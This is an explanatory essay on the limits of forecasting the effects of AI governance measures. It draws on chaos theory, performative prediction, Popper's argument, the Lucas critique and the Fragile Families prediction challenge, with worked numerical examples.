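# How Predictable Are the Effects of AI Governance Interventions?

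## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI governance is the effort to shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence through laws, treaties, export controls, technical standards and company commitments. Anyone who proposes such a measure predicts that the world will be better with it than without it. These predictions are hard to make and hard to check, even years later. People in the field still disagree about whether much of the past work on AI safety and governance did more good than harm. They call this sign uncertainty, because nobody knows whether the overall effect is positive or negative.

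Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who worked on alignment and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that the alignment community's strategy has driven a big part of the progress in AI capabilities and produced little meaningful progress on alignment itself, which would mean that work intended to make AI safer has brought the danger closer.

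People disagree about why the sign of an intervention's effect is so hard to know. Some think social and political processes are chaotic, so small accidents get amplified and no amount of study would have revealed the result beforehand. They doubt that research on strategy could remove the uncertainty, and suspect it would take something like the ability to run a great many simulations of societies like ours. Others think everything looks chaotic until somebody understands it. The paths of the planets seemed arbitrary before Kepler found the laws behind them, and perhaps AI policy is waiting for a similar discovery. On this view, simulations can't get around the lack of a theory, since the easiest way to build a good simulation is to have a good theory of the thing simulated.

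The Kepler example shows that apparent disorder can hide a simple law, which is a reason not to give up early on finding one. But some processes really are chaotic, and the example does not show whether AI policy is one of them. Both sides can accept that social processes contain some inherent chaos, but they disagree about how much. Answering that question requires specifying exactly what is being predicted, by whom and when.

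### Interventions and their effects

A governance intervention is an action meant to change how people develop or use AI. Its effect is the difference between what happens with the intervention and what would have happened without it, and only one of these outcomes ever occurs.

Suppose a country starts to require licences for the largest AI training runs, and the yearly number of serious AI incidents falls from 40 to 30 over the next three years. The law's effect is the difference between 30 and the number there would have been without it, which the observed record does not show. The law added five incidents if better engineering would have brought the number down to 25 anyway, and prevented 30 if the number would otherwise have risen to 60.

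The same gap appears in real disputes. *Situational Awareness* is a widely read memo on the race to build advanced AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. As Ngo reads it, insofar as the memo called for such a race, much of the reasoning was that the race would happen anyway and might as well be slightly safer. Ngo thinks this was self-deception. The dispute is about what would have happened without the memo, which nobody can observe.

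A state forecast predicts what the world will be like ("there will be 30 incidents"), while an effect forecast predicts the difference an intervention will make ("the law will prevent ten incidents"). Skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. A forecaster could correctly predict the 30 incidents by extending a trend, without knowing what effect the law had. Doctors can know from trials that a vaccine halves the risk of infection, but not how many people will fall ill next winter. Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if some event occurs, look like effect forecasts but often are not, because the event may be more likely under conditions that also affect the outcome.

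### Four things one might want to predict

"Will this policy work?" runs together several questions of very unequal difficulty.

The narrowest question is whether the policy will be adopted. For the licensing law, that means whether a particular legislature passes a particular bill by a particular date. Forecasters can use vote counts and past bills, and the outcome is soon known and rarely disputed.

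The next effect is the direct result, which is whether developers apply for licences and whether fewer of them start very large training runs. Judging this already requires a comparison with what would have happened without the law, but the causal chain is short, and similar rules in other industries give some guidance.

Most advocates care about the long-run result, meaning whether the law changes the chance of a catastrophe, say, ten or twenty years later. By then, the law's effects will have depended on many other people's choices. Developers may have moved abroad, a regulator may have gained expertise that it later used for something else, and a rival government may have copied the rule or taken advantage of it.

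The last term is the sign, meaning whether the good outweighs the harm. It can be easy to predict when every pathway points the same way, but it is very hard when large effects pull in opposite directions. Suppose a law lowers risk by 20 units through caution at home and raises it by 18 through faster work abroad. The net benefit is 2 units, so an error of a little over a tenth in either estimate is enough to flip the sign. People may also disagree about what counts as a benefit, and no forecast can resolve that.

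Success at predicting something easy is poor evidence of how well we can predict something hard. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, complain that researchers who study prediction routinely overlook this. They point out that forecasting a city's flu cases a few days ahead is very different from forecasting the next avian flu pandemic months ahead.

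### Dice, comets and the phrase "in principle"

The same paper illustrates the dispute with a comet and a die. A forecast can fail because the data or the model were not good enough, or because the event itself is to some extent unpredictable. The comet is an example of the first kind of failure. Nobody could say when the comet of 1682 would return until Edmond Halley connected it with earlier sightings. Uncertainty that better data, concepts or models would remove is called ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. The roll of a fair die is an example of the second kind. The best forecast gives each face a one in six chance, and it will still be wrong about most rolls. Uncertainty that would remain even with the best possible data and model is called irreducible, or aleatoric.

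Whether a die roll is unpredictable depends on what the forecaster knows. A die obeys the laws of mechanics, so someone who could measure its speed, spin and height exactly as it left the hand might well be able to say how it would land. The uncertainty is irreducible for a gambler who must bet before the throw, but a laboratory with fast cameras might be able to reduce it. Calling something unpredictable "in principle" therefore means little without stating the information set, which is everything the forecaster is allowed to know when making the forecast. For an AI law, this might be the public record. It might also include the internal documents of every AI company or, at a fanciful extreme, the state of mind of every legislator.

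Whether a system is predictable can depend on how far ahead one forecasts, so the question also needs a time horizon. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, a forecast that starts out a thousandth of a unit off will be about a whole unit off after ten days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. The planets Kepler studied are chaotic over very long periods. Astronomers can compute their positions thousands of years ahead with great accuracy, but not hundreds of millions of years ahead.

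AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that chaos theory can prove certain predictions impossible for any intelligence when the initial state is slightly uncertain. We can often still predict other things, such as the statistics of the motion.

This qualification matters a great deal for the effects of policies. Suppose the licensing law prevents five incidents a year on average, and luck (who finds which bug, which official falls ill) moves the yearly count up or down by a standard deviation of 10, with or without the law. If luck is identical in the world with the law and the world without it, it cancels out when we subtract one count from the other, and the law prevents five incidents every time. But a law changes who meets whom and what gets built, so events may take a different course altogether. If luck in one world is independent of luck in the other,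 the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of about 14, the square root of 10² + 10². If luck is also normally distributed, the law would increase the number of incidents about 36 times in 100.

Both sides of the dispute could be right about such a law. Nobody could know beforehand what it would do in the one history that happens, but good research could still establish that it was worth passing. The best reason to want many simulated societies is that many runs would show the law's average effect, provided the simulation was faithful enough.

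### Scoring forecasts

Researchers use a few standard measures of accuracy, and it is easy to read too much into any of them.

R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for. If four countries adopt the same incident-reporting rule and companies in them then file 2, 4, 6 and 8 reports, the average is 5. Someone who guessed 5 for every country would be off by 3, 1, 1 and 3, and the squares of those errors add up to 20. A forecaster who said 4, 4, 6 and 6 would have squared errors adding up to 8, for an R² of 1 minus 8/20, or 0.6. A perfect forecast scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a forecast worse than guessing the average scores below 0.

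Martin and colleagues use R² to measure how predictable outcomes are. In their simplified model, success equals a function of "skill" plus luck, where skill covers every stable attribute of the person or product. Someone who measured skill perfectly and knew exactly how it translates into success still couldn't predict the luck. The highest possible R² is therefore 1 minus the share of variation in success that remains among cases of equal skill.

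Suppose the first two of the four countries were alike in everything anyone could have known beforehand, and so were the last two. Suppose also that many more countries of the first type would average 3 reports, and many more of the second type would average 7. The best possible forecast is then 3, 3, 7 and 7. Its squared errors add up to 4, so its R² is 0.8. The forecaster who scored 0.6 therefore lost 0.2 to ignorance and another 0.2 to irreducible uncertainty.

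In real cases, researchers don't know the true ceiling, which was set at 0.8 in the invented example. They know only how well the best model so far has done, and the ceiling is at or above that. We would expect a low R² if society is chaotic, but also if the models are bad.

For events that either happen or do not, the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. A forecaster gives one bill an 80% chance and it passes, and gives another 30% and it fails. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and the score is 0.065. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25. (Some tournaments add together the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all these figures.)

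Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies. If a forecaster gives ten bills a 70% chance each and seven of them pass, those forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Calibration is valuable, but it doesn't show whether a forecaster can tell which bills are more likely to pass. Suppose 100 AI bills come before a legislature and 20 pass. One analyst hasn't read any of them but knows the usual passage rate, and gives every bill a 20% chance. A colleague who has studied the sponsors and committees gives 20 of the bills an 80% chance, and 16 of those pass. The colleague gives the other 80 bills a 5% chance, and 4 of those pass. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the colleague has a Brier score of 0.07 and the analyst has 0.16 (lower is better), because only the colleague distinguished between the bills.

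Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model, by Bakshy and colleagues, that predicted how widely posts on Twitter would spread. On average, its predictions matched the outcomes almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.98. For individual posts, R² was about 0.34, so roughly two thirds of the variation was unexplained. Martin and colleagues take this combination to imply that at least part of the remaining error is inherent randomness. They may be right about Twitter, but calibration alone cannot establish it. The analyst who gave every bill 20% was also perfectly calibrated, and that analyst's error came from not having done the reading.

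### Before the start or after it

The last distinction is between ex ante forecasts, made before a process begins, and early-observation forecasts, made after watching its first stage. Martin and colleagues call the second kind "peeking" and give the example of a film's total takings. Anyone who has seen the opening weekend's figures can predict the total fairly well, but by then the film has been cast, shot and marketed.

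Early observation works so well largely because of cumulative advantage, in which things that do well at first tend to keep doing well, whatever their quality. A forecaster can therefore use a film's early success to predict its later success without knowing what caused it. An ex ante forecast must use features that someone could have known beforehand, and perhaps changed, such as the script or the release date. This makes ex ante forecasting harder, but it is also why Martin and colleagues think only ex ante forecasts can guide the making of a film.

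Much the same is true of laws. Once a dozen governments have copied an AI rule, it is easy to predict that more will follow. That forecast can still help an official deciding whether to amend the rule, but it comes too late for the legislators who had to decide whether to pass it.

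## Theoretical arguments about the limits of social prediction

Meteorologists, economists and philosophers have given reasons why forecasts about society might fail. Four of their arguments bear on whether the effects of an AI law are impossible to predict or just not yet known. A better model of how people behave would remove some of the limits they describe, but others would remain however good the model was.

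### Small errors that grow

Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it. *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) contrasts this idea with a discovery by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), Lorenz studied equations that contain no randomness and whose solutions stay within bounds but never settle into a repeating cycle. Such solutions are ordinarily unstable, so two starting states that differ very slightly can develop into very different ones. Lorenz found this behaviour in a system of only three equations describing a fluid heated from below. Since nobody can observe the atmosphere without some error, he doubted that anyone could precisely forecast the weather far in advance.

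The exponential growth of errors in a chaotic system is on average proportional to e^(λt), where t is time and λ measures how fast neighbouring paths separate. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. The horizon is therefore

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error).

If errors double every period, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69. For an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerated error of 1, the formula gives 6.9/0.69, or ten periods, as in the earlier example. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely adds only ten more periods, so the horizon depends far more on how quickly errors double than on the quality of the data. With the same initial error, the horizon is ten weeks if errors double weekly and ten years if they double yearly.

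Lorenz later described a stricter limit on prediction. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains that a forecaster using his 1963 model can predict as far ahead as desired by making the initial error small enough. In his later work, the forecast cannot extend past a finite horizon, however small the initial error. This can happen in a turbulent fluid because errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones. If observing eddies half as large adds a day to the forecast, halving the size again might add only half a day, and the next halving a quarter of a day. Continuing to halve the size indefinitely would then add no more than two days in total.

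Nobody has written down the equations of a society, so these results apply to politics only by analogy, and the analogy may fail. Many institutions damp small disturbances. If the official due to sign a licence falls ill, a deputy signs it, and a month later the illness has made no difference. At other times the effect of a small disturbance grows, as when one legislator's absence changes the result of a close vote and the law that passes stays in force for decades.

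The best reply to the pessimistic reading of Lorenz comes from climate science. Forecasts of the weather on particular days become useless after a couple of weeks, yet anyone can predict that in twenty years July in Paris will still be warmer than January. Two weather paths that start close together soon separate, but both stay within the same range, and each kind of weather occurs about as often on one as on the other. Long-run averages depend on whatever sets that range, such as the strength of the sunlight, and not on the starting state. Climatologists can therefore estimate the effect of greenhouse gases on the planet's average temperature.

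Doing the same for AI policy involves two difficulties that climatologists mostly avoid. First, climatologists know the physics that sets the range, but no comparable theory exists for the number of AI incidents in a country. Second, the averages must be stable. If a small accident can push a society into a different long-run state, for instance by starting a war over chip factories, then histories that begin almost alike may differ even in their averages.

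### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike the weather, people react to forecasts about themselves. Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued in 1928 that this made economic forecasting impossible, because any forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election forecasts, answered Morgenstern in 1954. They distinguished private predictions, which influence nobody, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction could still come true after people had reacted to it.

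Suppose a regulator publishes a probability p that a serious AI accident will happen this year. Companies take more care when p is higher, and the actual probability is 0.8 − 0.5p. If the regulator publishes 0.8, the actual probability is 0.4, and if it publishes 0.4, the actual probability is 0.6, so both forecasts are wrong. A forecast stays accurate after publication only if p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives a p of about 0.53.

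A self-consistent forecast is a published probability that equals the actual probability after people react to it. One exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the actual probability jump. If we plot the actual probability against the published one, the curve runs without a break from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal.

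Finding this point can be much harder than proving that it exists. A regulator who could measure the actual probability each year might publish last year's figure as the new forecast. In the example, the forecasts would run 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and approach 0.53, because each change in the forecast moves the actual probability only half as far. If companies reacted more strongly, so that the actual probability was one minus the forecast, the forecasts would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 and never reach 0.5, the forecast that would have been correct. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecasters in the 1954 models must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe them. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that once an economy contains uncertainty, a statistically correct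 public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data.

A consistent forecast can also be impossible when the reaction to it changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose the regulator sends inspectors to every AI company whenever the published probability of the accident is one half or more. The inspectors always prevent the accident, and without them it is certain to happen. No published probability can then be correct, because any forecast below one half guarantees the accident and any forecast of one half or more prevents it. Such thresholds are common wherever officials act on predictions. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed level.

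Performative prediction is a branch of machine learning that studies forecasts which influence what they predict. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that forecasters who randomise can stay calibrated even when the reaction to their forecasts changes abruptly. In the inspection example, the regulator could toss a coin each year to decide whether to publish 49.9% or 50%. Accidents would happen in about half of all years, matching the average forecast, so the forecasts would pass any calibration test too coarse to distinguish 49.9% from 50%. They would also be nearly useless, because the forecast would be almost the same every year. Perdomo proves that forecasts can be calibrated in this way while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

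Perdomo's method also needs many repetitions. In each round, the forecaster publishes a forecast, observes the outcome and adjusts. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. A hospital that scores thousands of patients a year can learn this way, but a government that signs one AI treaty can't.

Accuracy may not be the right aim for a public forecaster. In the first example, the regulator who publishes 0.53 is right, because accidents then happen in 53% of years. A regulator who published 0.9 would be badly wrong, but would cut the accident rate to 35%. Some forecasts instead help to cause what they predict. When people hear that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A widely believed forecast that governments will race to build advanced AI may work the same way, because believing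 it gives each government a reason to race.

This argument applies only to forecasts that are published and believed, so it does not affect a ministry that keeps its estimates private. Even when a forecast of a law's effects is published, its influence need not make it less accurate. If an analyst's report that a law would prevent five incidents persuades the legislature to pass it, the estimate is as accurate as before. The report makes the estimate wrong only if it changes how companies behave under the law, perhaps by convincing them that the risk is under control. Grunberg and Modigliani themselves concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction lie in private prediction, that is, in working out what would happen if the forecast were not published.

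### Discoveries nobody has made yet

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, argued against historicism, the belief that history develops by fixed laws towards a definite end. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out the argument as Popper gave it in 1957. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. So nobody can predict the future course of history, and no theory of historical development can serve as a basis for such predictions. This argument doesn't depend on chaos or on people responding to forecasts.

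Popper thought the second premise convincing in itself, since anyone who could fully describe tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He also offered a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A faster computer might work out what slower minds were about to discover, but it still could not predict its own discoveries, which would become part of the history to be predicted.

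One objection to Popper's argument is that people can expect a discovery without knowing what it will be. An engineer may be confident that the cost of training a given AI system will halve within two years, because it has halved before, without knowing which technique will do it. Popper accepted that trends exist and can be useful to observe. But he insisted that a trend is different from a law, because it can stop or reverse when the conditions that produced it change, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. This is a good reason to be cautious about such forecasts, but they can still be useful. Popper's argument works much better against descriptions of future inventions than against estimates of when some invention will come.

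Another of Popper's arguments applies to anyone who hopes to predict the effects of AI policy as reliably as astronomers predict the motions of the planets. Astronomers can make firm predictions centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. Such systems are rare, and modern society is not one of them, so Popper saw no reason to think that people who can predict eclipses will be able to predict revolutions. His point holds even if good laws of social behaviour exist. To use a law to predict when something will happen, a forecaster must also know that the necessary conditions will be present and that nothing will interfere.

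Popper himself said that his argument does not rule out predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will follow", and a forecast of a policy's effect has this form. The argument rules out predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences the outcome. The effect of a seat-belt law depends very little on future discoveries, but the effect of the law in the previous section, which requires licences for the largest AI training runs, depends on them heavily. If researchers find a way to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation, dangerous systems will fall below the licensing threshold, and the law will burden companies without covering the systems it was written for. Legislators cannot describe such a method in advance, but they can let the regulator move the threshold.

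Popper drew a similar lesson for politics in general. He favoured "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government pursues one specific goal at a time, looks for unintended harm and corrects its mistakes. This approach is sensible when mistakes show up early and can be undone. It gives much less guidance on a measure meant to prevent a single catastrophe, because there may be no smaller failures to learn from.

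### People who adapt to new rules

People change their behaviour even when the technology they use stays the same. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticised how governments used statistical models of the economy. The equations in these models summarise decisions by households and firms. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which in turn depend on government policy. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models", so an equation fitted under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

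His best-known example concerns inflation. In a simplified version, output rises half a percent above its normal level for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. Inflation has averaged 2% for decades, so everyone expects 2%. In a year when it happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above normal. A statistician who sees many such years will conclude that two extra points of inflation raise output by 1%. But if the government raises inflation to 4% permanently, people come to expect 4%, and output returns to normal instead of staying 1% higher as the statistician's model predicted.

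The half-percent figure can also change. A seller whose price goes up has to guess whether customers want more of this product or all prices are rising. If policy makes the general price level more erratic, sellers will attribute more of each price rise to inflation, and surprises will affect output less.

The statistician's model forecast output well until the policy changed. Lucas argued that the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to its value for evaluating policies. This is an especially clear case of the difference between state forecasts and effect forecasts. An analyst may know that 100 training runs a year exceed a certain size and infer that a law requiring a licence for such runs will lead to 100 applications. But developers who want to avoid the licence may shrink their runs to just below the threshold, and then there may be only 40 applications.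 No amount of data from before the law would show this directly, because nobody then had a reason to stay below the threshold.

Economists disagree about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026), Rudebusch found in 2005 that it had only modest importance for models of monetary policy, and thought the statistical tests were probably strong enough to detect a shift. But Lindé had concluded in 2001 that a standard test could not detect the problem in samples of realistic size. Economists agree more that small policy changes are safer to predict. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) discusses an argument by Leeper, Sims and Zha that if a change is modest enough, the public will take a long time to notice it, and estimates from past data remain usable in the meantime.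 Lucas had warned, however, that some changes shift behaviour at once, such as a tax surcharge announced as temporary, which people have little reason to treat as a lasting loss of income.

The usual remedy is to model the decisions themselves. A forecaster who knows what developers want and what their options cost can work out what they will do under a rule nobody has tried, but it is difficult to get the structure of such a model right. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) restates the critique for AI systems that learn to predict an economy. Such a system can predict correctly under a new policy rule if it has learned the economy's underlying structure, but not if it has learned only the patterns produced by the old rule, and more data from the old rule will not correct this.

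Lucas concluded that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a rule that is fixed, announced and well understood, because the outsiders and the people affected expect the same thing from the government. He thought they could not do so when policy changes through a series of unexplained decisions. He also thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to assess a 1962 American tax credit accurately, because the measure was new and nobody could be sure what companies thought the government would do next. Most AI laws are new in the same way. This supports the view that poor concepts and models limit our predictions, since the uncertainty Lucas described would shrink if we better understood how companies make decisions.

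### Whether AI removes the limits

AI might supply some of the missing understanding, but Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, doubts that it will be enough. The title of his paper, *The AI Calculation Debate* (Sunstein, 2024), refers to a twentieth-century dispute over whether a central authority could plan an economy without markets. Friedrich Hayek, who opposed planning, argued that the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers are about to move away, and a foreman knows which machine is likely to break. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words and soon goes out of date, so no planning office can collect it.

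Sunstein argues that AI faces the same shortage. No AI could have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. Sunstein attributes these failures to missing data, and explicitly not to randomness. Too many factors are involved, and people influence one another, which can produce cumulative advantage. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, Sunstein grants that an AI which knew "everything about everything" might predict even the most complex events. With rich enough data, a powerful system might in principle also give an accurate range of probabilities, though he expects the range never to narrow much for some problems.

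In the terms used so far, Sunstein is describing ignorance that nobody can cure in practice. Such ignorance may limit a forecaster almost as much as randomness would. By Lorenz's formula, when errors double quickly, even enormous improvements in data extend a forecast by only a few weeks.

The best reply to Sunstein is that the supply of data can grow, and that forecasting a policy's effect takes less data than planning an economy. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, cites recent arguments by Acemoglu and by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that AI may reduce the advantage of people with local knowledge, although Zou still agrees with Hayek. A planner must know how much each shop needs, while an analyst of the licensing law needs only its average effect, and mistakes about individual companies partly cancel out. If estimates for 100 companies are each off by about 10 units,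 independently of one another, their average will be off by only about 1.

That reply weakens when companies copy each other, because the mistakes then all point in the same direction. Some of the data also does not exist yet, because a company's lawyers may not know how they would respond to a rule that nobody has proposed. Still, a policy-maker has to choose among the available forecasts, and human ones are often poor. Sunstein (2023) himself finds in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* that algorithms are likely to improve on human judgment in many settings, because they reduce both bias and noise.

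None of the four arguments includes the measurements needed to apply it to the licensing law. Someone would have to find out how fast small disturbances grow in the AI industry, how strongly companies react to published forecasts, how much of the danger depends on methods still to be invented, and how quickly developers rearrange their work around a new rule. Lorenz's results, for example, don't establish how fast disturbances grow in the AI industry. If they double every week, a three-year forecast of the yearly incident count can't be accurate in detail, but if they usually die out within a month, chaos hardly affects the forecast.

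## Mass prediction challenges: life outcomes and online cascades

Organisers can measure how predictable social life is with today's data and methods by giving many research teams the same data and asking them to predict the same outcomes. They hold back some of the outcomes and score every team on those, so a model cannot score well merely by memorising the data it was given. Because many teams take part, nobody can blame a low best score on one team's poor methods.

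### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), was a competition of this kind that ran from March to August 2017. It used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families when the child was born and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. For half of the families they also received six outcomes from age 15, and they had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. They could check their progress on some of those families, but the organisers kept the results for the rest secret until the end.

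Two of the outcomes were the child's school grades and grit (perseverance). Two others were whether the household had been evicted and whether it had faced material hardship, such as hunger or unpaid bills. The last two were whether the child's main carer had lost a job and whether they had taken part in job training.

Many of the 160 teams that made valid submissions used machine learning. The best R² was about 0.2 for material hardship and for grades, and about 0.05 for grit, eviction, job loss and job training. An R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only about a tenth smaller than guessing the average for everyone, because the square root of 0.8 is 0.89. An R² of 0.05 makes it less than 3% smaller.

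The best submissions were only somewhat more accurate than an ordinary regression on just four variables that an expert on families had picked, and many submissions were less accurate. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age 9.

Salganik and colleagues point out that the task was also easier than real forecasting, because participants could see the outcomes for half of the families. If evictions had become more common since the children were nine, participants could have seen this in the training data. Someone making a forecast when the children were nine would not have had that data.

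The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions. Even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth, so combining the predictions hardly improved them. Every team predicted most families well and the same few badly. The size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method.

This makes it unlikely that a better choice among the methods of 2017 would have changed much. It doesn't show whether the hard cases were hard because of luck or because of facts missing from the data, since every team lacked the same facts. The pattern also comes partly from arithmetic. Suppose 6% of families are evicted, and every team gives every family a 6% chance. Each team's squared error is then 0.88 for a family that is evicted and 0.004 for a family that isn't. The errors vary only between families, even though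 no team has learned anything about any particular family. Salganik and colleagues found that for eviction, job loss and job training, the large errors were for families where the event happened.

The results were awkward for researchers, who had published more than 750 articles using data from the study. Salganik and colleagues suggest several ways to reconcile the results with this research. Researchers may understand child development less well than they thought. Prediction may be a poor test of understanding, since one can correctly describe the wealth gap between black and white Americans without being able to predict any individual's wealth. Or existing theories may be correct but incomplete, because they do not explain why individual lives should be hard to predict.

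Six outcomes are a small sample, and the organisers might have happened to pick hard ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, therefore used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, with an R² of 0.63 for whether the main carer was married to the child's other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income.

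Even for these outcomes, most of the complicated modelling was unnecessary. A regression on a single, automatically selected variable also reached 0.53 for income and 0.58 for marriage. Across all 484 outcomes, the median gain from the full procedure over a single variable was 0.01. For height, the full procedure reached an R² of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for a regression on the child's sex alone, but the simple model also reached 0.62 when the researchers manually added the child's height percentile at age 9.

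The height result supports the view that social prediction lacks good concepts, since one well-chosen variable helped as much as thousands of models. But doctors already knew from growth charts which variable to choose. Nobody has found a comparable variable for grit or eviction, although generations of social scientists have looked for the causes of both.

### What the interviews found

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They focused on school grades, which run from 1 to 4, and chose many children who had done much better or much worse than the Challenge's best model predicted. The person leading each interview knew neither the child's grades nor the prediction.

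A girl they call Bella had a happy early childhood with married parents in steady jobs. Then her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. By 15 Bella was struggling in class and getting into fights, and she later dropped out. A boy they call Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. During the one term when the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games there. His grade average was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother then stopped letting him work there, and his grades recovered.

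Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. Let Y be a child's grades and X everything the study recorded about the child up to age 9. Then

expected squared error = average of Var(Y | X) + average of (prediction − mean of Y given X)².

The first term, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error, is the variance in grades among children whose records are identical. A model must give all of these children the same prediction, so it can't be right about each one. The best available prediction is the group's mean, and the second term, learning error, measures how far the model's prediction is from that mean.

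Suppose only three children share the same record, and their grades are 2, 3 and 4. Their mean is 3 and their variance is 0.67. A model that predicts 3.3 for all of them adds a learning error of 0.3², or 0.09, so its average squared error is 0.76. Better training could remove the 0.09, but to reduce the 0.67, researchers would have to record something that distinguishes the children.

Bella and Charles illustrate one source of irreducible error, important events that happen after the last measurement. The study also failed to record some facts that existed at the time. A girl called Lola had an elderly neighbour who used to get her ready for school and grandparents who gave her family a home. No variable captured this network, and Lola's grades were well above the prediction. Other facts were recorded too coarsely. When a girl called Hennessey was asked at nine how close she felt to her mother,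 she chose the lowest of four answers. A child with a mildly distant relationship could have given the same answer, but Hennessey and her mother physically fought, and her mother sometimes threw her out. The model predicted 2.71 for her, and she got 1.25.

Records on more families reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Recording more about each family reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error because there are more possible combinations of answers to learn about. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Almost every child would then have a unique combination of answers, so predictions would depend on assumptions about which differences matter. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a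 model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate from the Challenge's 2,121 training families.

The interviews did not produce a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better. This is useful evidence because the interviewers were looking for such a list and had hours of conversation in which to find one. The individual stories are weaker evidence, because people can usually find a reason for bad grades once they know about them, and many children who lose a parent stay in school. To find out how much a record of deaths would have improved the forecasts, researchers would have to compare Bella with other bereaved children.

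### Whether anyone can know the ceiling

Lundberg and colleagues call an error irreducible when nobody can reduce it using the variables in that particular study. Hennessey's case shows how this differs from the randomness of a die roll. A fifth answer option on the question about her mother might have distinguished her from children with milder troubles, which would have removed some of the error.

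Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to such language for this reason. They argue that statements about predictability depend entirely on the information set, and that nobody can know whether research has reached the ceiling. They break down the gap between a prediction and the outcome as follows:

outcome = current prediction + gain from better inputs + gain from a better-measured outcome + gain from a better model + chance.

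Suppose a model predicts an average grade of 3.0 for a girl who gets 2.0, an error of 1.0. With perfect information about her, the model would have predicted 2.6, so imperfect information accounts for 0.4 of the error. The model learned from grades that children reported themselves, and children may misremember or exaggerate. If it had also learned from accurate school records, it would have predicted 2.5, so misreported grades account for another 0.1. The true relationship between a child's circumstances and grades, if anyone knew it, would give 2.3, so defects in the model account for 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is chance, which no research could remove.

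Researchers see only the total of −1.0, and they cannot work out how much of it is due to chance without already having the perfect data and the true relationship. Yan and Rahal conclude that researchers should make only tentative claims about predictability, limited to current data and technology. They give the example of epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that switch genes on and off. Researchers have only recently been able to collect and interpret these data on a large scale.

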